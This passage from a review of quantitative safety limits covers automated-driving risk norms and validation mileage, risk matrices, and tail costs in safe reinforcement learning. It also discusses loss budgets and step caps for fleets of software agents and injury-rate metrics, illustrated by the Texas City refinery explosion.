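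Warg and colleagues acknowledge that their limits don't control who bears the harm. A manufacturer might find collisions with children harder to avoid than collisions with adults, and let children account for all the fatal collisions the budget allows. The total would comply, but they think hardly anyone would accept it. A separate limit for collisions with children would prevent this, provided the sensors can tell children from adults. But someone has to think of adding that limit, and the same problem arises for other groups, such as wheelchair users or the residents of one district.

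They also admit that the norm may seem controversial because it openly states how many people a system may kill and injure per hour of operation. They respond that current standards also accept such harm, but less visibly. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) reports that regulation that assumes an absolute notion of safety can leave developers legally insecure. A published allowance for deaths would probably not reduce that insecurity. However, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports that road authorities want results they can explain to politicians and the public. It proposes estimating a vehicle's total risk by multiplying exposure, crash probability and severity for each scenario and adding up the results.

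A frequency limit accounts for differences between places better than a fixed exposure grade does. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, apply the norm to pedestrians. They require a mean time of at least 100,000 hours between collisions at under 10 km/h, rising tenfold with each further 10 km/h to a billion hours for impacts above 40 km/h. They assume that a car travelling at 50 km/h encounters a pedestrian in the road every 1,000 hours in town and every million hours on a highway. Dividing the time between encounters by the required time between collisions gives the permitted chance of a collision per encounter. For impacts above 40 km/h, that chance is one in a million in town and one in a thousand on the highway. Krook and colleagues also describe an earlier method in which a car that cannot meet the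 requirement for a road at a given speed has to drive more slowly there, so engineers can turn the frequency limit into a speed limit.

### Risk matrices and their defenders

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed the tables that many organisations use to turn a frequency grade and a severity grade into a priority. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10 per cent). Hazards with very different risks can share a cell, and the smaller of two risks can get the higher rating.

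Krisper retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One releases an ounce five times an hour, and the other releases ten pounds once a week. Under the risk matrix in an American military standard, both arguably get the top frequency grade. The small leak's severity is graded negligible, so it rates as a medium risk, while the large leak rates as high. Yet the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one. This comparison assumes that harm depends on the total amount of fuel. If the ground could absorb an ounce at a time but ten pounds reached a river, the matrix's ranking might be right.

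Risk matrices do worst when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare. Suppose a matrix scores probability and severity from 0 to 1, and rates a hazard "low" if both are under 0.5 and "medium" if exactly one is above 0.5. Consider only hazards whose probability and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 has a risk of 0.14 and rates low. A hazard with probability 0.1 and severity 0.65 has a risk of 0.065 and rates medium. Every low hazard in this group carries more risk than every medium one, so a manager would do better to rank them at random than to use the matrix. The blog Eight to Late (2009) remarks that such mixtures of hazards are quite common. One would certainly expect them in a fleet of vehicles.

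Some matrices are also coloured inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, describes a review in which most of the papers had this flaw.

Defenders of risk matrices reply that a group can fill one in during a single workshop, that everyone can read the result, and that the method works where data are scarce. Some blame poorly defined scales more than the matrix itself. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind them, whereas Krisper would avoid them altogether. But Krisper concedes that a missing important factor is as hard to detect in a quantitative analysis as in a matrix.

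The arithmetic in the ISO 26262 scheme is easier to defend than that in most risk-ranking schemes. Krisper objects in general to arithmetic on ranks, but he also describes the standard's three scales as logarithmic, and adding logarithms is a legitimate way to multiply. The grades are still coarse. If each grade spans a factor of ten, two hazards with identical grades on all three scales can differ almost a thousandfold in risk.

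Werling and colleagues, who advocate a largely quantitative approach, make a more serious argument for bands, based on software. No statistical method for validating software reliability is broadly accepted, so engineers rely on development methods that have worked in past projects and use a band to decide how strict those methods should be. Bands can serve this purpose with their numbers stated. IEC 61508, the general safety standard on which ISO 26262 builds, attaches a range of failure rates to each of its levels. The highest level covers permitted rates between one failure per billion hours and one per 100 million hours. Werling and colleagues would like ISO 26262 to adopt a similar table, with an acceptance criterion that manufacturers or regulators can set separately.

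### Three hundred million miles

Anyone who sets a frequency limit also has to show that the system meets it. Suppose that the limit is one death per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r, the probability of seeing none in m miles is e^(−rm). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below the limit, the test must be long enough that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through without a death. So

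m = −ln(1 − 0.95) / r ≈ 3 × 100 million = 300 million miles

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) discusses the same formula, which appears in an annex to ISO 21448. The standard covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example because a sensor is not good enough or the designers overlooked a situation.

A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need almost 14 years to cover the required 300 million miles. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. Even a good system may fail, since one with half the permitted death rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 million miles without a death. The result applies to the software that drove those miles, so it may not hold after a major update.

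The difficulty is greatest for the most important limits. Under the invented norm above, a fleet could show that slow collisions are below 4.3 per million hours by driving about 700,000 hours without one. Showing that it meets the fatality limit of 0.2 per million hours would take 15 million hours without a death. For the European Union's indicative figure of one death in ten million hours, it would take 30 million hours without a death.

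A company that builds a car first and then tries to prove its safety by driving it would need a large fleet and many years. Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap".

### Building the number from parts

Engineers can reduce the amount of testing needed by testing the steps that lead to an accident. In the annex to ISO 21448, the acceptable rate of harm is the product of the rate of some hazardous behaviour, such as braking too late, and three probabilities: that the situation makes the behaviour dangerous, that nobody averts the accident, and that the accident causes the harm. If the acceptable rate of harm is one per 100 million hours and the three probabilities are 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10, the car may brake too late at most once in 10,000 hours. Showing this would take 30,000 hours of testing without late braking, compared with 300 million hours if engineers tested for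 the harm directly.

The saving depends entirely on the three probabilities, which the annex treats as known from field data. Putze and colleagues object that these probabilities depend on the system. For instance, a car that only drives itself in traffic jams more often has a truck in front of it, so it is more exposed to ice falling from the truck's roof. They also point out that several behaviours can lead to the same injury, and the annex doesn't sum over them. Their corrected formula sums over every known chain of events that ends in the harm. Each probability in the formula needs its own evidence, or at least a reason why evidence isn't needed.

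*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) applies the standard's approach to automatic emergency braking. Its starting hypothesis is that the system is worse than acceptable, so the manufacturer bears the burden of proof.

The framework of Werling and colleagues is the most complete of the attempts covered here. BMW used it to develop and release a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. The framework requires the system to cause injuries at a lower rate than human drivers at each of three severity levels: light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal. It therefore closely resembles the risk norm, with limits taken from human performance and tightened by a safety factor. The limits exclude crashes that other people cause and the system cannot prevent.

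The designers divide each limit among scenarios, which they illustrate with simplified figures. A tree falling into the gap ahead of the car is so rare that they accept the risk without any countermeasure. An automatic lane change might need a lower failure rate than the planned sensors could achieve, in which case they advise dropping the feature. In another example, the car meets a vehicle stopped partly in its lane once every 50 hours. If the car never reacted, every encounter would end in a crash, and one crash in ten would be fatal. If this scenario is allowed one death per billion hours, the car must not fail to react more than once in every two million encounters. Under ISO 26262 the same hazard has severity 3, exposure 2 and controllability 3, which gives band B, and an engineer who saw only the band might not realize how strict the requirement is.

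At one encounter per 50 hours, two million encounters would take 100 million hours of driving. Werling and colleagues instead use a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and the vehicle brakes if at least two of them detect an obstacle. In a simplified calculation, one sensor misses no pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, another misses one and the third misses two. If their failures are independent, the combined system fails about once in 91,000 encounters. Testing the system as a single unit would take about 100,000 encounters to support the same estimate.

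The result of that calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that a condition such as spray against a low sun blinds two of the sensors together once in 10,000 encounters. The true failure probability would then be at least nine times the estimate, and there would be a 90 per cent chance of not seeing the condition in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues describe independence as an assumption for a first analysis, and a later stage of their framework looks for shared causes of failure, though that search relies on engineers suspecting the right causes.

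A frequency calculation can also produce a rule. In the blocked-lane example, simulation shows that the risk from this scenario alone exceeds the limit for the whole car, mainly because of the car's speed. Lowering its top speed everywhere would make the car much less useful. Fleet data show that vehicles stick out into the lane because traffic beside them is congested, so the designers limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lanes. The software can enforce this rule at every moment without counting anything.

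Dividing a budget among scenarios requires separate information on frequency and severity. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports this finding for driving systems built on vision-language-action models, which produce actions from images and text. It measures how much disturbance such a system can tolerate in each scenario before its planned path deviates too far. The threshold is the same for stop signals and passing manoeuvres, but exceeding it has severe consequences at stop signals and mild ones when passing.

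### What the calculation can establish

Design analysis can rule out a design before anyone drives the car, as in the invented norm, where adding 1.5 and 0.7 was enough to reject it. It can also show which assumption most needs data and whether an improvement would make much difference. A total below the limit shows that the car is safe enough only if the list of scenarios is complete, the probabilities are right and the dependencies between parts are known.

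Calculation cannot identify scenarios that the analysis left out. Werling and colleagues note that an ISO 26262 analysis will cover potholes only if someone has specified how the car should deal with bad roads. They also warn that traffic may change after release, possibly because of automated cars themselves. Calculation also cannot show that the limit is right, and Warg and colleagues leave the choice of limit to society and the state of the art.

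Werling and colleagues therefore continue the analysis once the vehicles are on the road. In their example, a team examines every emergency stopping manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock. If these manoeuvres unexpectedly cluster on one stretch of road, the company immediately switches the system off there, even if the whole fleet is well within its limits.

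## Simulation experiments: cost limits and fleets of software agents

Serious road accidents are so rare that a company may learn about the worst ones only after its cars go on sale. In a simulator, researchers can run a controller through the same task hundreds of times, record every violation and examine the worst runs separately. They can also change the limit and repeat the runs.

In much of this work, researchers train a controller by reinforcement learning with a limit on its average cost per episode (one attempt at the task). The cost is often just the number of unsafe time steps.

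In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined the worst episodes under such limits. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe-learning algorithms. In the navigation tasks, a simple robot must reach a goal, press a button or push an object while avoiding hazards. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and each violation adds 1 to the cost for every step it lasts. The limit is 25, so a robot that breaks one rule at a time may be in violation for 2.5 per cent of a full-length episode.

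Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three of these tasks. After training, they ran each controller for 100 episodes, with a new layout each time, and averaged the ten highest episode costs. This average estimates the conditional value at risk for the worst tenth of episodes, or "tail cost" for short. They call a controller tail-safe if its tail cost is 25 or less. No algorithm met this limit on any task, and tail costs ranged from 110 to 455, which is 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

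The paper's title fits only a few of these controllers, though. Eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task in the comparison also exceeded the limit on average, so anyone who looked at the mean would have noticed. The ninth, which used constrained policy optimization, had a mean cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139. It also earned a return (total reward) of only 2.9 on a task where three other algorithms earned about 25. A later comparison on a pushing task supports the title better, because two algorithms would have passed an inspection of mean cost alone. One had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76, and the other had a mean of 20 and a tail of 204.

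### When a controller can avoid bad episodes

Perhaps the algorithms only needed a better constraint. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds:

- The controller learns to predict whether a violation lies ahead, and pursues reward only where it predicts none.
- The controller receives the unspent part of its 25 points as an input, and gets a penalty instead of reward once it has overspent.
- The penalty for cost depends on the tail of recent training episodes, or an estimate of it, instead of the mean.
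- The controller learns a whole distribution of future costs for each action, and the penalty applies to the upper end of that distribution.

Of the 17 controllers measured in full on one of the goal tasks, including one with no constraint, none was tail-safe. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose.

Controllers that had almost stopped working still had very bad episodes, perhaps because a controller that has learned to do very little can leave the robot inside a hazard. The cost counts time steps, and in the worst navigation episodes the violations continued through much of the run. Tetteh and Fleming also suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go.

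The results were different for four simulated bodies that run, walk or hop, where each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, penalises the predicted tail of future costs and explores optimistically during training. Every controller it produced was tail-safe on three of the bodies, and four out of five were on the fourth. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it had a tail cost of zero and a return of 2,868. Two standard algorithms had returns of about 3,150 and 3,250 with tail costs near 600, so OQ-SAC's return was roughly a tenth lower. Some of the standard algorithms' extra return presumably came from speeding.

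Some controllers were tail-safe without a limit on the tail. A variant of OQ-SAC that penalised the average predicted cost was tail-safe on both bodies tested. A standard algorithm was also tail-safe on those two bodies when trained to an average cost of 10 or 5 instead of 25, although only one controller was trained at each setting. A stricter average was therefore enough for these tasks, but it reduced the return on HalfCheetah to 1,693.

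Tetteh and Fleming conclude that designers can control the tail when a controller can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. On HalfCheetah, all 200 of OQ-SAC's test episodes stayed within the limit, with a median return of 2,931. On the button task, only 7 per cent of episodes were safe, though some of those had a high return. On one of the goal tasks, the safe episodes had almost no return.

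They present this as an association, and they acknowledge a problem with it. Every task with a controllable tail involved running, walking or hopping, and every task without one involved navigation, so some other difference between the two groups could explain the pattern. To vary a single task, they trained OQ-SAC on a goal task with different numbers of hazards:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | Tail cost |
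|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

Apart from the case with two hazards, the tail cost rose with the number of hazards. No setting was tail-safe, and they trained only one controller for each, so the experiment cannot show where control becomes possible. It does show how a count of bad episodes can mislead. With two hazards, six episodes in 100 exceeded the limit, and with one hazard, ten did. But the six must have cost at least 177 each on average, compared with 41 for the ten. (The worst ten episodes with two hazards cost 1,162 in total, and the four that stayed within the limit account for at most 100 of that.)

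### Limiting the tail directly

In a second study, limiting the tail of the cost distribution does not seem to have reduced performance. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small wheeled robot to cross a simulated arena, ten metres square, with eight obstacles. Each step within half a metre of an obstacle adds 1 to the episode's cost. Coming within 40 centimetres counts as a collision and ends the episode. Their method, VIA, is designed to keep the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes to 10 or less.

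VIA reached the goal in 98.3 per cent of episodes and collided in 1.7 per cent when its cost limit covered the worst tenth of outcomes. Two methods that limit the mean cost reached the goal in 90 and 64 per cent. VIA's success rate fell as its limit covered more outcomes, to 90 per cent for the worst half and 86 per cent for the worst nine-tenths.

He and colleagues attribute this to the task, in which a robot that avoids danger is also more likely to reach its destination. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, a robot can continue after hundreds of violations, so avoiding them may conflict with earning reward.

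The form of the limit does not fully explain VIA's success. Two other methods also limit the tail, but they reached the goal in 88 and 76 per cent of episodes, less often than the better of the two methods that limit the mean. All the methods used the same basic learning algorithm and network design, so much seems to depend on how each estimates and enforces its limit.

He and his colleagues also tested how the trained controllers would handle small sensor errors. For each state on the robot's path, they calculated the range of actions that the controller might choose if its readings were slightly off. They then simulated nine actions from that range and classed the state as safe if none led to a collision. VIA was safe in 99.1 per cent of states. The method with the lowest average cost was safe in 97.4 per cent, so choosing a method by average cost would have meant choosing one that was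 less safe by this measure.

The share of safe states is also an imperfect measure of safety. A controller with no safety limit came second, at 98.4 per cent, although it collided in 15 per cent of episodes. When He and colleagues moved VIA to a physical robot for 500 trials, collisions rose to 8 per cent, but the share of safe states stayed at about 99 per cent.

### Fifty purchasing agents

All of these limits apply to one robot. When many systems act at once, each can comply with its own limit while the total grows too large. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated this for a company with fifty purchasing agents, each a program in which a language model decides what to buy. (The simulation itself contains no language models, only orders placed at random.)

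Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, at a limited rate. The company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a trading day. The day has 1,000 time steps, and an agent normally proposes an order with a probability of 0.0005 per step, which makes about 24 orders a day for the whole fleet. For 50 steps, however, a price alert makes buying attractive to every agent and raises the probability to 0.05, which produces about 125 more proposals. The median order is worth about $15,000, and the company recovers 75 per cent of an order's value on average.

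In all 300 runs, every purchase was within the local limits, but the fleet's losses exceeded the $250,000 tolerance. Losses averaged about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. They reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. Losses grew almost in proportion to fleet size because twenty times as many agents place about twenty times as many orders, while the tolerance stayed the same. A real company with a thousand purchasing agents could probably tolerate larger losses, but it still could not tell from the local limits when the fleet had exceeded its tolerance.

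The proposed remedy is a shared account, which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call the irreversibility budget. Before an order goes out, a trusted program outside the agents' control calculates a charge against the budget. The charge is the 95th percentile of the loss that would remain after cancellation, compensation and any other recovery. In the simulation, the company recovers at least 48 per cent of an order's value in 95 per cent of cases, so the charge is 52 per cent of the value, or $10,400 for a $20,000 order.

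The program then checks the order against three budgets, for the agent, for its workflow and for the company. It approves the order only if, in all three,

charges already reserved or committed + new charge ≤ budget

It reserves the amount in all three accounts before the order goes out, so two agents can't spend the same allowance. Because the charge is proportional to the order's value, ten small orders use as much of the budget as one large order with the same total.

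With this budget set equal to the tolerance, the fleet stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs. Losses averaged 0.48 times the tolerance. This is expected when the budget is fully used, because orders lose 25 per cent of their value on average, while the program charges 52 per cent to the budget (25/52 = 0.48).

The drawback of this safety was that the budget let through only 14 per cent of orders during the alert. It had let through all routine orders before the alert, but once the alert had used up the day's budget, routine orders had to wait too. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler partly solved this by letting a reviewer approve a limited number of extra orders. This restored 93 per cent of business after the alert and added $75,000 of exposure, though the company had approved it.

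The experiments also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all purchases once observed losses reach the tolerance. Total losses came to 1.03 times the tolerance when losses appeared immediately, and 2.2 times when they took 50 time steps to appear. A quota on incidents has the same weakness, since an operator can count an incident only after it has happened.

Sharing the limit kept losses down, and charging orders against it by type allowed more business within the limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared charges by type with a shared cap on face value in a workload that mixed refundable and final purchases. At the same level of safety, charges by type let through 1.8 times as much value, though this advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike.

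To guarantee the same tolerance, a shared quota on the number of orders would have to assume that every order could be for $50,000 with nothing recovered. The fleet could then place only five orders a day, and routine business alone needs about 24. A looser quota might well work on most days, because most orders are much smaller, but the study does not test one.

### When the charges are wrong

These good results depend on correct charges, and the budget failed often when Mohammadi and Bindschaedler changed that assumption:

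| Condition | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges at half their true value | 32% |
| Correct charges, budget set at twice the tolerance | 33% |
| Shared shock cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| Same shock, with new charges after five time steps | 39% |

Halving the charges has the same effect as doubling the budget, since either change lets through twice as much, and the simulation gives almost the same figure for both. Charges set at four times their true value allowed only 5 per cent of the proposed purchases by value, which a company would notice. It would not notice charges that were too low until the losses arrived, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend erring on the high side.

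The shared shock is harder to guard against. Charging each order at the 95th percentile of its loss is cautious when losses are independent, because most orders lose much less than that and make up for the few that lose more. When recovery falls for every order at once, they no longer make up for each other. A $20,000 order still costs the budget $10,400 but now loses $15,000 on average, so actual losses exceed the company's limit while the account shows the company within it.

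Raising the charges after the shock starts helps only if it happens almost immediately. A delay of ten time steps was no better than never reacting, probably because the alert triggers about 2.5 proposals per step, so most of the orders that fit into the remaining budget have gone through after about seven steps. The budget also fails when effects are misreported.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found that agents given the same task took the same kinds of external action far more often than chance would predict. This is not very surprising, since repeated attempts at one task call for similar actions. The finding supports the assumption that agents respond alike to a shared trigger, but it provides little evidence of how often a company's agents would encounter such a trigger and act together.

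Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue that counting actions is not enough, because a cancelled draft and a signed long-term contract each count as one. But their irreversibility budget is itself a numerical risk budget, and an operator enforces it as strictly as any quota. The experiment therefore supports weighting actions more accurately by irreversibility and sharing the accounting across agents, but it gives no reason to abandon numerical limits.

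A single numerical limit also suits purchasing unusually well, because the losses are all in dollars. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets for losses that share no common unit, such as money, exposed data and damage to a company's reputation.

### Pricing actions by class

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, applies the methods of insurance to a wider range of actions by software agents. A program sorts every action into one of seven classes according to its effects. Reading data, adding records and making small payments go ahead at no charge. The other four classes have a price, and each has a fixed substitute for when the price does not fit the remaining budget:

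| Class of action | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Changing existing records | Work out the change without applying it |
| Deleting or overwriting data irreversibly | Log the request |
| Making a large payment | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Committing to something with an outside party | Refer it to a human operator |

Like risk bands, each class has a required treatment, but actions within a class can still use different amounts of the budget. A $50,000 refund uses more than a $5,000 refund even if both count as large. The threshold between small and large payments does not change with the remaining budget. Otherwise, an agent with a generous budget might get large refunds through without using any of it.

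Chen wants the prices to cover the losses over a whole sequence of actions. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and each action's price has a 99.95 per cent probability of covering its loss. The chance that at least one price falls short is then at most 100 × 0.05 per cent, or 5 per cent, whether or not the losses are independent. However, each price must meet that 99.95 per cent probability given everything that has happened so far. A fall in recovery rates that the pricing model missed would break this guarantee, as it broke the purchasing budget. Prices this cautious also use up the budget sooner.

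Chen compared four settings: changes to a database, customer refunds, and recorded runs of retail and airline service agents. The budget needed to release half of the agents' actions ranged from 289 to 6,457 in the study's units, a factor of 22. A budget of 1,000 would be generous in one setting and tight in another, so an operator can't simply copy a limit from one application to the next.

In a further test, three language models proposed changes to a real database. With a low budget, the program prevented all losses. This was not a demanding test of the prices, because the program refuses most priced actions when the budget is low enough. The models also differed in how often they kept proposing new actions after a refusal, so two models with the same task and the same limit may need different budgets.

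### Caps on steps and spending

Many developers put simpler limits on software agents, such as a maximum number of steps or maximum spending. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a step limit on 600 computer tasks. In each task, other agents supply outdated or contradictory information, and the agent has to find out what is true and often fix something. The reference solutions take about 10 steps on average, and the usual limit was 20.

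Raising the limit from 20 to 40 steps helped some models much more than others. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gained less than two percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 12.8 per cent of the tasks with 20 steps, 29.2 per cent with 40, and 30.7 per cent with 60.

Gemini 3.5 Flash used up all 20 steps on 89.2 per cent of the tasks because it kept repeating tool calls, and it solved only 3 per cent. When set to reason less before each action, it ran out of steps less often and solved 13.5 per cent. A step limit stops such loops and limits the cost of a failed run.

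A step limit can also stop a model that is slow but competent. GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks in the main comparison, 28.7 per cent, with a higher limit than the other models. Its median run took 27 steps, so a 20-step limit would have cut off more than half of its runs, unless the model had planned differently with fewer steps available.

None of these figures measures harm. A run that fails by doing nothing gets the same result as one that fails by switching off the wrong system, and a step that reads a file uses as much of the quota as one that deletes it. Lai and colleagues found that even the best models failed at more than 58 per cent of closing actions, such as releasing a lock on a shared resource or handing work over to another agent. Running out of steps can't explain this, because Claude Opus 5 reached the step limit on only 0.5 per cent of the tasks. An agent can stop after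 ten steps, well within its quota, and leave a shared file locked so that other agents can't open it.

Another paper sets out more exactly what such caps can guarantee. In Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj's *Bounded Loops* (2026), each part of a job has a worker, a separate check that the worker cannot alter, and a maximum number of attempts. A failure late in the job can send earlier parts back for repair, which restores their allowance of attempts. If the parts allow m₁ to mₙ attempts and the whole job allows R repairs, the total number of attempts is at most

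(R + 1) × (m₁ + … + mₙ)

A job with ten parts, three attempts per part and two repairs can take at most 90 attempts, so the operator knows the maximum before the job starts. The proof requires a single repair limit for the whole job. With a separate limit for each part, two parts could keep repairing each other forever, because each repair would restore the other's allowance. The purchasing agents also needed a shared limit, because local limits did not bound their total.

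A hard stop can do damage if it interrupts an agent halfway through a change. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore set part of the budget aside so that the system can write a handover note when it stops. While preparing their paper and software, they also found six limits that they had declared but never enforced.

A cap also doesn't show that the agent has done the job properly, which is what the separate check is for. In tests on a catalogue of agent programs, 47 such checks accepted work even when the thing they were supposed to examine was missing. All 47 had passed code review.

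### The choice of harm model

The experimenters decide what counts as harm in a simulation, and this choice can matter more than the form of the limit. In Tetteh and Fleming's running tasks, a step slightly above the speed limit counts the same as one far above it. Their tail cost therefore singles out the episodes with the most violations, which might not be the most dangerous ones. The limit is 25 for all eight tasks. The simulations do not include injuries, so no one can say whether 25 violations would hurt anybody.

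He and colleagues also assign a cost of one to each step within half a metre of an obstacle, whether the obstacle represents a wall or a person.

In the purchasing study, the program sets its charges using the same distribution that generates the losses, so the charges are correct. A real company would have to estimate them from its own records, which may contain few serious losses. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that this makes the budget look safer than it would be in practice. They add that the simulation overstates the number of refused orders because it leaves out refunds that would free up part of the budget.

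A simulation can still show that a set of limits fails under assumptions that its defenders would accept. For example, fifty buyers that each comply with their limits can together exceed a shared tolerance, and showing this does not require a realistic model of a market. But the 59 per cent failure rate under a shared shock depends on the shock size that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose, so a company cannot use it to estimate how often its own budget would fail.

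## Outcome data: injury rates in industry and crash rates on the road

Records of real accidents don't depend on a harm model that an experimenter chose, although someone still has to decide which events to record. Industry has much longer records than driverless cars do. American employers have used a common definition of a recordable injury for about half a century. It covers any work-related injury or illness that needs more than first aid, causes loss of consciousness, or leads to time off, restricted work or a transfer. Companies turn these injuries into a rate:

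rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

The recordable injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what a hundred full-time employees work in a year. A rate of 1 therefore means about one recordable injury a year for every hundred full-time workers. Companies use the rate to choose contractors, judge managers and set bonuses. A limit on the rate is a quota on injuries, adjusted for hours worked.

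### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a processing unit after maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how they pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for more than three hours without draining any. A gauge showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate alarm did not go off. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers and injured another 180 people.

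The refinery had been doing well by its injury rate. In July 2004, managers told a visiting BP executive that the rate was the site's "best ever". On 15 March 2005, the site's business plan included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months. Two days later, and six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might also be the best ever.

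The Board objects that BP treated its very low injury rate as a measure of process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. An injury rate mostly reflects frequent, minor accidents, which can become rarer while pipes corrode and gauges fail. BP's rate also counted a death the same as an injury, so the three deaths at the site in 2004 raised it only as much as three cuts that needed stitches would have.

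Other figures showed the danger more clearly. Between 2002 and 2004, incidents in which the refinery lost containment of a substance rose from 399 to 607 a year. Over the same period, the share of process safety tasks that staff completed fell from 95 to 79 per cent, against a target of 90. The manager responsible said completion had fallen since 2003, when BP removed this measure from its bonus formula. BP's executives considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

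Injury rates don't count chemical releases or overfilled towers that hurt nobody, and the refinery also missed many such warnings from the unit that exploded. The unit's stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in earlier years. Staff left three of them out of BP's databases and filed the other five as environmental releases, and the company investigated only two as safety incidents. In the five years before the disaster, liquid rose above the range of the tower's gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, but operators did not report this.

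The workplace safety regulator concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, and the Board concluded that this had similarly drawn attention away from rarer but catastrophic accidents.

At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety at its US refineries, the journalist Izundu reported. In its opening statement, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warns that a long period without a process accident may lead to complacency. According to the CSB, the panel made ten recommendations, including that BP's board of directors monitor safety performance more closely. The CSB also called on BP to adopt new safety indicators.

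The Board describes good practice as using both leading and lagging indicators of process safety. A leading indicator measures whether people are doing what keeps the plant safe, such as completing inspections on time. A lagging indicator measures what has already gone wrong, such as the number of near misses. Both can be counts, so BP could keep using numbers, but the investigators wanted it to count events closer to the causes of an explosion. Safety+Health reports that, in a review twenty years after the disaster, the Board listed the development and tracking of safety indicators among the industry's advances. This shows that companies adopted the idea, but not that explosions became rarer as a result.

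The Texas City explosion shows that a refinery can have an excellent injury rate and still be close to disaster. One case cannot show how often this happens, because investigators don't write similarly detailed reports on refineries that have low injury rates and don't explode.

### How much of an injury rate is chance

The best-known attempt to test injury rates on a larger scale comes from the Construction Safety Research Alliance, a group of companies and academics. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) studied the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), defined above, in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*. Several of them had used TRIR in their earlier research to decide which safety practices worked.

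Suppose that injuries occur independently at a constant true rate of one per 200,000 hours worked. A company that works 200,000 hours then has a 37 per cent chance of no injuries, a 37 per cent chance of one, and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. If it records one injury, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate, based on that record alone, runs from 0.18 to 5.66 injuries per 200,000 hours.

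This makes a quota on injuries unreliable over short periods. Suppose a client allows each contractor one injury per 200,000 hours. A contractor whose true rate is 1 will exceed the limit by chance in about a quarter of 200,000-hour periods. A contractor whose true rate is 2 will stay within it 41 per cent of the time.

Larger companies have the same problem to a lesser degree. Hallowell and colleagues compare an invented company that had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours with one that had 24 in 6 million hours. The rates are 1.4 and 0.8, but their intervals, 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. A company would need about 300 million hours of work and about 1,500 injuries to establish that a rate of 1 lies between 0.95 and 1.05.

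The second part of the study uses 15 years of monthly figures for injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies. For each company, the researchers fitted statistical models to past injury rates and checked how well the models predicted later ones. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 per cent of trials, so the researchers described the rate as 96 to 98 per cent random. They needed at least 100 months of data for reasonable predictions. They also found no association between changes in the injury rate and deaths.

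The arithmetic is sound and is enough to rule out many everyday uses of the rate, such as paying a bonus because a small site went from two injuries to one. The empirical findings need more caution. If a company's true rate never changed, its monthly figures would vary only by chance and no model could predict that variation, but the long-run average would still show whether the company injured more people than its competitors. "96 to 98 per cent random" therefore describes short-term changes and does not mean that the rate contains almost no information.

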